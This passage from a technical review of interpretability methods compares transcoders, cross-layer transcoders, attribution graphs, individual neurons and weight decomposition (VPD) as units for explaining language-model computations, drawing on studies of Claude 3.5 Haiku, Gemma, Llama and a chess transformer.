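| Pythia 410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

In Pythia 160M, an ordinary transcoder scored 78.7% on detection, but it raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the autoencoder did. The linear path therefore seems to improve accuracy more than readability. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) focuses on skip transcoders for the same reason. However, W_skip is a dense matrix that nobody has interpreted. If many MLP layers are nearly linear, as Balogh's results suggest, W_skip could be computing much of their output.

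### Replacing every MLP layer at once

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all of a model's MLP layers together. At Anthropic, they trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from the stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The replacement for the MLP output at layer *ℓ* is

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

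where *z* with the superscript *ℓ′* is the list of feature activations at layer *ℓ′*. The aim is to avoid having a separate feature in each layer for the same thing. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder represented them all with features in layer 1.

This design takes a lot of compute to train, because each layer needs a separate set of value vectors for itself and every later layer, or 3,240 sets for an 80-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues reply that you train it only once and can then study any number of prompts. They add that their method also works with ordinary transcoders or even neurons. Open software such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) now makes training easier.

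The main test is whether the model still makes the same predictions after the replacement. Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. When it replaced all the MLP layers, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out easy cases by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, but 50% agreement still makes the transcoder a poor substitute for the original layers.

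### Attribution graphs

To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local replacement model" for one prompt. They run the original model and save its attention patterns, its normalisation divisors and its MLP outputs. Then they make two changes to the replacement:

1. They freeze the attention patterns and divisors at the saved values.
2. At every layer and position, they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. If the real output is (4, 1) and the transcoder gives (3.5, 1), the error term is (0.5, 0).

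The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the researchers added error terms to make up the difference. Every direct effect of one feature on another is now linear. The researchers map these effects in an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The strength of a connection is the earlier feature's activation times a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of the strengths of the connections leading into it.

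Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the nodes and connections that most influence the answer. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand.

The best-known example comes from a companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

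The graph suggests that the model works out the state before the capital, at least in part. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced the matching capital.

*Circuit Tracing* gives a similar account of how the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Features for "sport" promote many sports, and features for Michael Jordan promote words related to basketball. Suppressing either group greatly weakened the answer but had less effect on the other. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' finding that separate contributions add up to the right answer. The graph is much messier at Jordan's name, where the important features include one for several celebrities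 and one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan.

Some interventions have more puzzling results. For 36 + 59, Haiku has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 made it answer 91, not the 92 you would expect if both numbers ended in 6.

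### How reliable are the predicted effects?

These interventions test the graph against the original model, but only coarsely. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, reversed their activations instead of setting them to zero, and chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, so the tests don't show what would happen if those patterns could change in response.

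The strength of the connection between two features in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. When the same change was made in the original model and the local replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The two models diverged much more over further layers. A graph is therefore better evidence about a single step than about a long chain of steps.

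### Transcoders in other models

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried the method on the "greater-than" task in GPT-2 small, where Hanna and colleagues had already traced the answer to the late MLP layers. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, it reports the features that most influenced the model's answer to "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some promoted later years, as expected. But the highest-ranked feature for one answer promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the start year. Another affected the answer only when the start year was 11, and a third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

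These features look more like a set of special cases, and less like a comparison, than the neurons in the original study did. This may be partly because Goodfire selected them using one prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many. Dunefsky and colleagues got a simpler result when they studied the same task with an ordinary transcoder and about 100 start years. A handful of features in the second-to-last MLP layer recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to do as well. However, performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature on their list, because that feature raised the scores of all years equally.

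Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied Leela Chess Zero, which treats each square of the board as a token. They replaced its MLP layers with transcoders and its attention layers with sparse versions. Three chess players rated how consistent the pattern behind each unit's activations was, from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, and the original neurons averaged 2.05.

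In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. When the researchers ablated a feature that detects White's pawn on g2, which seemed irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability rose to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board instead raised it to 91.7%. The close match is good evidence that they understood what the feature detects. Their explanation of the mistake, that the network overvalued defence, is more speculative.

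Researchers have also applied transcoders to a protein model and an image generator. The figures below show how well each replacement works, but they can't be used to rank the replacements because the measures differ.

| Model | Replacement | Active features | Match with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer language model | Cross-layer | 88 per token | 11.5% error |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Cross-layer | 235 per token | 21.7% error |
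| GPT-2 small | Cross-layer | 79 per token | 59% token accuracy |
| Leela Chess Zero | One per layer, plus sparse attention | 30 per square in each layer | Over 60% of variance explained in every layer |
| ESM2 (proteins) | Cross-layer | Not given | 82–89% of performance kept |
| Image generator, image tokens | One per layer | 82–605 per token | 4–30% error |
| Image generator, text tokens | One per layer | 23–394 per token | 0.1–1.1% error |

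The protein results are from Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), and the image results are from *DifFRACT* (2026). A small error doesn't always mean that a transcoder is good. *DifFRACT* attributes the low error on text tokens to MLP layers that change their input relatively little, which makes them easier to imitate.

### What the graphs leave out

Error terms are the most obvious gap. They affect other nodes in the graph, but nothing explains where they come from. When someone asked Haiku, in scrambled capital letters, to write malware, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* objects that such black boxes defeat the purpose of seeking an interpretable circuit, and that some of the error may be irreducible. Ameisen and colleagues reply that they found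 useful mechanisms despite the errors, and that larger transcoders leave less unexplained. That is a fair defence of their successful cases, but it doesn't help with unusual prompts like the scrambled malware request.

Freezing attention leaves another gap in the graph. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", and omits the interesting part, which is how attention selected that token. Sparse replacements for attention, like those in the chess study, may eventually fill this gap.

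Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because several narrower features were each active on only some of the prompts. This is called feature splitting, and it got worse as the transcoders got larger.

A related problem, feature absorption, follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose one feature stands for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Using both on "lion" incurs a larger penalty than using the second alone, so training can build "starts with L" into the lion feature. The general feature then doesn't activate on "lion", an exception missing from its description. Paulo and colleagues found absorption about as often in transcoders as in autoencoders. Grouping features by hand reduces the problem for one prompt, but takes a lot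 of work and depends on the researcher's judgement. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that features at several levels of generality would be a better solution.

The fixed weights between features are also less informative than the formula suggests. Because millions of features share one residual stream, two that are never active on the same text can have a large weight between them by accident. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. But the results then depend again on the choice of text, and the adjustment can hide cases where one feature prevents another from becoming active. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes an early attempt to avoid the problem by training each feature to depend on only a few earlier ones.

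### The same output by a different route

A transcoder with no error might still compute its output differently from the original layer. Olah (2025) gives a simple example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The original layer takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each one separately. Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs mixed with one input that was repeated many times, which had 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere.

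A faithful transcoder needs three active features for that input, one for each 1. The trained transcoder instead learned a single feature that responds to the whole input and produces the whole answer. This gives the right output with a lower sparsity penalty, but the transcoder has memorised an input that the original layer had not. A researcher who trusted the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the original layer had memorised that input.

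Changing the first number slightly can reveal the difference. In the original layer, only the first output changes, but the memorising feature changes all three. When Olah added a penalty for such differences, the memorising feature disappeared. He describes the note as very preliminary and doubts that matching these responses perfectly would be desirable in a real model with superposition.

Cross-layer transcoders can make a bigger mistake and skip whole steps. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand. It checks whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true and exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. With 1 for true and −1 for false, the first layer computes

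$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

and does the same for *c* and *d* to get *g* and *h*. The second layer computes ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1), which is 1 only if both conditions hold.

Ordinary transcoders recovered these two steps. The cross-layer transcoder also reproduced every output perfectly, but its second-layer features never activated. Its first-layer features responded to combinations of the four inputs and wrote the final answer directly, so a lookup table replaced the two-step calculation.

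Once an early feature is active, the sparsity penalty encourages it to write the later steps too, because this adds less to the penalty than activating separate features for them. The penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's value vectors joined end to end, so a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a total length of √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write one such vector have a combined length of 4.

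Lange and colleagues found signs of the same thing in real models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In the cross-layer graphs for Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers made nearly all the contributions to the answer.

The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to conflicting conclusions. Gemma has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With ordinary transcoders, this prediction came partly from general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing those features made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its graph looked like pure memorisation.

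The made-up licence is good evidence that the general features affect the model's predictions, but it doesn't show which graph is right about the real licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer version could be correct there. Their toy network also has only 16 possible inputs, which makes a lookup table unusually easy to learn. One commenter suggested testing the transcoders on inputs outside those 16, where a lookup table should fail.

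Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the risk themselves. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other across layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this. If the original model also relies on this reinforcement, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

Lange and colleagues suggest limiting how far ahead a feature can write. With a limit of five layers, an 80-layer model would need 390 sets of value vectors instead of 3,240, which would also greatly reduce the compute needed for training. They would prefer to penalise the length of each value vector separately, so that features no longer get a smaller penalty for spreading their output across many layers. They haven't tested either idea. A commenter who tried the separate penalty on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across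 layers.

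## Are the model's own neurons a good enough unit of analysis?

A transcoder can produce the right output through a different computation from the original layer's. Analyzing neurons avoids this risk because they are part of the model. Researchers turned to learned features because most neurons seemed too polysemantic to explain much. Three recent studies argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. The evidence mostly supports this argument for later layers, but not for early ones.

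### The case for learned features

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) found that 100 random autoencoder features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet were, on average, significantly more interpretable than 100 random MLP neurons from the same model. In a smaller sample that the researchers inspected by hand, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which used a language model to describe features and neurons, also found that features scored higher.

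Features also seemed better than neurons for interventions. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) traced behaviours to small sets of features, then ablated those that people judged irrelevant to the task. This worked significantly better than ablating neurons, even though the neuron method had an unfair advantage.

But features also have an advantage that has little to do with meaning. Training keeps most of them at exactly zero on any given token, while a gated neuron nearly always has at least a small activation. Comparisons between features and neurons therefore depend on which of a neuron's activations you count.

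### Neurons on autoencoder benchmarks

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues put neurons through SAEBench, a set of tests designed for autoencoders. They tested a layer's neurons as they are, and also a sparse version that keeps only the ten largest activations at each token. As a baseline, they ran the tests on randomly initialised layers. These are some of their results for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

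| | Autoencoder | Transcoder | All neurons | Top ten neurons | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations from a description | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Classifying texts with a few units | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
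| Share of the variance explained | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons and learned features are about equally interpretable. Some of this similarity is less impressive given the results in the last column. On descriptions, the autoencoder scores 0.10 above random weights, while the full set of neurons scores only 0.03 above. Keeping only the top ten neurons closes most of the gap with the autoencoder, but those ten explain just 16% of the variance in the layer's output and classify texts worse than random weights do. Autoencoders are clearly better at removing a spurious correlation, such as one between gender and profession, though the researchers found these scores unstable.

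One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from. The researcher found a clear pattern in 14 of the ordinary neurons, 18 of the top-ten version, 15 autoencoder features and 27 transcoder features. Most of the transcoders' lead came from shallow patterns such as a single word. Each group had between 8 and 11 units with a more abstract meaning. With one judge and 50 units per group, small differences mean little, but most of the autoencoder features, like most of the ordinary neurons, had no clear pattern.

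### Why the choice of coordinates matters

A unit can be easy to describe and still be useless for explaining an answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues asked how many units it takes to account for a behaviour, rather than how easy each unit is to describe. They used a subject-verb agreement benchmark in which the model should, for example, prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

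They measured the logit difference *m* between the two verbs, kept a chosen set of units, and replaced all the others of the same kind with their averages. The score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit only}} - m_{\text{all averaged}}}{m_{\text{full model}} - m_{\text{all averaged}}}$$

If the difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything averaged and 4.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. They also averaged the circuit and kept the rest intact. A good circuit scores close to 0 in that test, because the rest of the model can't do the task without it.

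Earlier circuit studies used the MLP layer's output as the baseline for comparison with learned features. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before the output matrix instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. They attribute the difference to the activation function, which singles out the neurons' coordinates but not those of the output.

Suppose one neuron detects plural nouns, and all 4,096 entries of its value vector contribute equally to its effect on "have". Keeping that neuron preserves the whole effect, while keeping 100 coordinates of the layer's output preserves only 100/4,096 of it, or about 2.4%.

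### RelP: scoring neurons with frozen nonlinearities

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, too many to patch one at a time. Gradients give a score for every neuron at once. For a pair of prompts, you multiply the difference in a neuron's activation by the gradient of *m*:

$$\text{score} = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

In deep networks this can be a terrible estimate of what patching would do. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) tested it on GPT-2 Large with a task that requires choosing between two names. For MLP outputs, its correlation with real patching was 0.006, compared with 0.956 for the paper's own method, also called RelP.

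RelP uses the same formula but computes the gradient in a simplified version of the model. Like attribution graphs, it freezes attention and the normalisation divisors. It also freezes part of the activation function. Llama uses SiLU, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, and RelP treats this factor as a constant.

For example, an input of −1.28 has a factor of 0.22, so the output is −0.28. This is the lowest point of the SiLU curve, where the slope is zero, so judging by the ordinary gradient, the input would seem to have no effect. With the factor frozen, the slope is 0.22 and the input is credited with the whole output, −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28.

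Gated neurons need one more correction because they multiply two readings. If the readings are 3 and 2, the activation is 6, ignoring the frozen factor. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the first and 2 × 3 = 6 for the second, a total of 12. The "half rule" halves both results so they add up to 6. Without it, a score would double every time its path went through a gated layer.

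Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to choose neurons, then tested those neurons in the original model. Neuron circuits found with integrated gradients had needed to be somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. RelP removed this difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. It also took less compute, because it needs one backward pass through the model, while their version of integrated gradients took ten.

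Two hundred neurons is a small circuit, but the task is simple and the sentences follow fixed templates. The connections between neurons were much less sparse, and it took about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness of 80%. The automatic descriptions also weren't much help. For example, one important neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, but its description begins "words indicating qualities or categories".

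### Dallas, Texas and Austin in neurons

The same study repeated the Dallas example in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers had traced this example with transcoders in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study used RelP to pick out 257 neurons for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", then selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

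They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the change matched the group's label. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

Changing only the activation of one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence that single neurons can have a consistent role in a chain of reasoning. The six groups are weaker evidence, because the researchers already knew which groups to look for and left out more than 90% of the circuit. Some neurons also fit their labels only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un".

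### Two reading directions per neuron

If neurons and transcoder features give such similar circuits, they may partly be the same thing. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this by looking for transcoder features that copy a neuron. A feature has one key vector but a gated neuron has two reading vectors, so they first had to work out what a gated neuron responds to.

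Most strong activations occur when the gate reading *g* is large and positive, where the activation function barely changes it. The activation is then roughly the product of *g* and the other reading *u*, which equals [(*g* + *u*)² − (*g* − *u*)²]/4. When *g* + *u* is large, the activation is strongly positive and the neuron adds its value vector to the stream. When *g* − *u* is large, the activation is strongly negative and the neuron subtracts that vector. The neuron therefore has two effective reading directions, the sum and the difference of its reading vectors.

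Shabalin and Piotrowski treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, which makes sense when the two have unrelated meanings. They also keep only the strongest activations at each token, usually 32 to 128 per layer.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its key vector is close to one of a neuron's effective reading directions and its value vector is close to that neuron's value vector, where "close" means a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Such matches are far beyond coincidence, since in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, the best match between a random direction and one layer's 20,480 units would typically have a cosine of about 0.09.

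The table shows how common these copies are two thirds of the way through four Gemma 3 models, with a cutoff of 0.6.

| Model | Share of transcoder features | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Features that copy neurons are a minority, but they are active much more often than the rest. This helps explain why Ye and colleagues, who counted features rather than activations, got such a different impression. They found that 66% of transcoder features in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B had no similar neuron and only 3.2% had a very close one.

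The measured share of activations that are copies also depends on the cutoff and the choice of layers. With a cutoff of 0.7 and an average over the whole second half of each model, copies made up more than half of activations in seven of 13 transcoders, and 14% in the transcoder with the lowest share.

### Do the other features describe the layer?

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that the copies are also the only part of a transcoder that reliably corresponds to the original layer. One test uses the layer's local derivative, or Jacobian, a matrix that shows how a tiny change in each input number would change each output number. For a transcoder, it is a sum over the active features:

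$$J = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} v_i\, k_i^{T}$$

The cosine similarity between this matrix and the real layer's derivative in Gemma 3 4B was about 0.3. The copies alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05.

The test somewhat favours copies, because the real derivative is a sum with one term per neuron. It also covers only tiny changes, while researchers usually make large interventions. Still, 0.3 is a poor match for a replacement layer, and the same number of the layer's strongest neurons generally scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

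Another test was to retrain the transcoder from different random starting weights and see which features appeared again. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the second run, and about 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match, and 10,500 of those were copies of neurons. Making the transcoder 32 times wider therefore added few stable features.

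But those transcoders used the TopK rule. With JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own activation threshold, a transcoder with 262,000 features had about 67,000 that recurred and only 13,000 that were copies of neurons, so most of the recurring features were not copies. The researchers acknowledge that they can't explain these features, which are the best reason to doubt that everything in a transcoder except the copies is arbitrary.

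The 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B provide a more concrete test. In one transcoder, the researchers found 87 features that write to the same directions as those neurons. Of these, 63 closely matched a neuron's value vector. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 features reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Subtracting only the 63 reduced it to 75.2%, and subtracting only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The researchers dismiss the 24 as artefacts of training, but this doesn't explain why removing both groups lowered accuracy so much more than removing the 63 alone.

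### What transcoders find that neurons miss

Transcoders reproduce a layer's output more accurately than a small set of neurons does. In Gemma 3 4B, the strongest neurons alone were a very poor replacement for the layer. When researchers added a trained linear map to correct the neurons' output, the neurons matched the model's final predictions better than transcoders did, but still reproduced the layer's output less accurately. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reproduce doesn't affect the model's behaviour. They may be right, but they trained the linear map partly to match the predictions, which gives the neurons an advantage over transcoders trained only to reproduce the layer's output.

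Transcoders most clearly outperform neurons at detecting particular phrases. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "public health", the researchers found the transcoder feature and the neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected the pair. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each one contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of pairs with transcoder features and 0.0% with neurons.

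Neurons that fail this test can still carry information about phrases. The Pythia neuron that responds to "prime factors" would fail, because fragments of German words activate it more strongly. But the result does show that these phrases have no neuron of their own, as you'd expect if early layers store them in superposition. How much better transcoders do than neurons varies. In Qwen 3 4B, one transcoder scored 21.7% and another only 2.6%, compared with 0.6% for neurons.

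Neurons also become harder to interpret at weaker activations. In one test, a language model read ten texts for each of two units and had to choose which unit a further text belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range.

Transcoders may also separate the meanings of a mixed neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". One transcoder had features whose strongest activations were all on "red". A combination of four neurons matched one such feature's value vector with a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron.

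This is one example, and the corresponding feature in Google's transcoder for the same layer still mixed "red" with "transparent". Separating meanings may not require a transcoder. The researchers took 50 random neurons and grouped each neuron's strongest activations by which other neurons were active at the same time. A language model could tell these groups apart 93% of the time, about as often as with groups based on the researchers' best transcoder.

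### Choosing a unit for the task

Neurons are a sensible starting point for tracing an answer through the later layers. They need no extra training, they leave no reconstruction error, and many of the features in a transcoder graph would be copies of them. They are also the natural choice for changing the model, because each one is already in the weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski picked 41 neurons in Gemma 3 27B that seemed related to apology and distress, and multiplied their value vectors by −4. When users kept rejecting the model's answers to impossible puzzles, the share of conversations that ended in a visibly frustrated response fell from 66% to 31%. Scores on two general benchmarks didn't change.

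Transcoders are more useful for early layers and for rare, specific patterns such as phrases. In the first third of the layers, copies of neurons made up at most a third of the features in attribution graphs, so a list of neurons would miss much of what those graphs show. Transcoders can also help with a neuron that seems to mix several meanings. In that case, it is worth checking that the new features recur when you retrain the transcoder and that removing them changes the model's behaviour.

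Mixture-of-experts models are a harder case for transcoders. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B has 131,584 neurons, or about 263,000 units if you count positive and negative activations separately. A typical transcoder has almost exactly that many features, so even a perfect one might only list the neurons. The one that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained copied only about a quarter of them. They recommend at least four times as many features as neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for these models. Neurons may also be more specific in mixture-of-experts models. In the experts of Gemma 4 26B, the word-pair test succeeded for 20.1% of pairs, far more than in the ordinary models.

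Most of these recommendations rest on automated scores, which can be badly wrong about what a unit detects. In the word-pair experiment, a simple classifier using single neurons from one early layer separated the target phrases from similar ones with a score of 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet for none of the selected neurons did the example that activated it most strongly contain the target phrase.

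## Can the weights themselves be broken into meaningful parts?

Neurons often mix several meanings. A transcoder is a separate network, so it doesn't show how the layer's own weights produce its output. Some researchers try to avoid both problems by splitting the weights into meaningful parts, while others train new models whose weights are easier to read. Both approaches can be more exact than a transcoder, but so far the evidence comes mostly from small models and single layers.

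### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta$$

Each piece is a column times a row, like the change that ROME makes to a matrix. It takes the dot product of the input with *v* and writes *u* in proportion to the result. The matrix *Δ* holds whatever the pieces leave out, and training makes it very small. There can be more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can handle features in superposition. (ROTATE splits the weights of one neuron at a time, whereas a piece here can involve every neuron in the layer.)

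You can write any matrix as such a sum in endless ways, and most of them mean nothing. The researchers' method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), looks for a sum in which only a few pieces matter on any given token. A helper network reads the model's activations and gives each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. The researchers then multiply each piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

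A piece with importance 1 always stays unchanged, while one with importance 0 can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1 and the model's predictions should stay the same.

This is much stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces together. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the logit for "her" and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that only removes them together would classify both as unimportant. But removing only the second raises the logit by 5, so VPD has to count both as important.

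The strict test also discourages feature splitting. For example, a matrix that leaves two-dimensional inputs unchanged needs two pieces, one to copy each number, and the input (1, 1) uses both. A decomposition could add a special piece that maps (1, 1) to (1, 1), with *Δ* subtracting that piece to keep the sum right. This input would then seem to need only the special piece. But the test requires that unimportant pieces can be left in without harm, and leaving in both copying pieces changes the output to (2, 2). Leaving in just one gives (2, 1) or (1, 2).

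### The training loss

VPD minimises five terms, with constants *β* that set the balance between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

The multipliers have too many possible combinations to test, so the first two terms measure how much the model's predictions change for a sample of them. The random term draws the values of *r* at random, while the adversarial term uses an optimiser to search for values that change the predictions as much as possible. The last term is the mean of the squared entries of *Δ*.

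The other two terms keep the number of important pieces small. If *s* is the sum of a piece's importances over a batch of text, each raised to a power *p*, then, apart from dividing by the number of tokens,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} = \sum_c s_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$$

The frequency term is meant to split up pieces that do two unrelated jobs. If a piece does one job on four tokens and another on four different tokens, the importance term is 8 whether the piece stays whole or splits in two. The frequency term is 8 log₂ 9, or about 25, for the whole piece, but 2 × 4 log₂ 5, or about 19, for two separate pieces.

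### Ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which they trained themselves. They split all 24 attention and MLP matrices into up to 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 were still in use after the decomposition was trained, and the model needs 205 of them for an average token. The table shows the model's loss with different pieces in place, and how much of its original training it had taken to reach the same loss.

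| Weights in use | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without *Δ* | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces partly removed at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the 205 or so important pieces at each token, the model predicts text about as well as it did after an eighth of its training (last column), even though the losses look close. Much of what it learned later must depend on pieces that VPD classifies as unimportant.

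The helper network is also a large black box, so the rule for when each piece matters is complex, even though the pieces themselves may be simple. The network's published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It can read every layer and every position in the text, including later positions.

The most serious weakness appears when the search for damaging combinations runs longer. This table shows how far the predictions then diverge from the original model's, where 0 means no difference.

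| Steps of the search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the tokens the original model expected become 2.3 times less likely, on a geometric average. At 25.3, they become nearly a hundred billion times less likely, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces ruins the model's predictions.

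Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to expect perfect robustness. Suppose 10,000 unused pieces each shift a logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down. The shifts cancel out, but an attacker who removes only the downward ones leaves a shift of 50. To make it harder to exploit small errors in this way, they forced the attack to use the same multipliers on all 128 passages in a batch. The attack still succeeded, which suggests that the decomposition has systematic flaws as well. They don't know how much robustness is enough, but expect that substantially more is achievable.

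### Pieces compared with transcoders

The same study replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders and compared the results with VPD. For the same number of active units, VPD raised the loss less. This held for three ways of counting units. But the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output, while VPD was trained on the model's final predictions, which the test measured.

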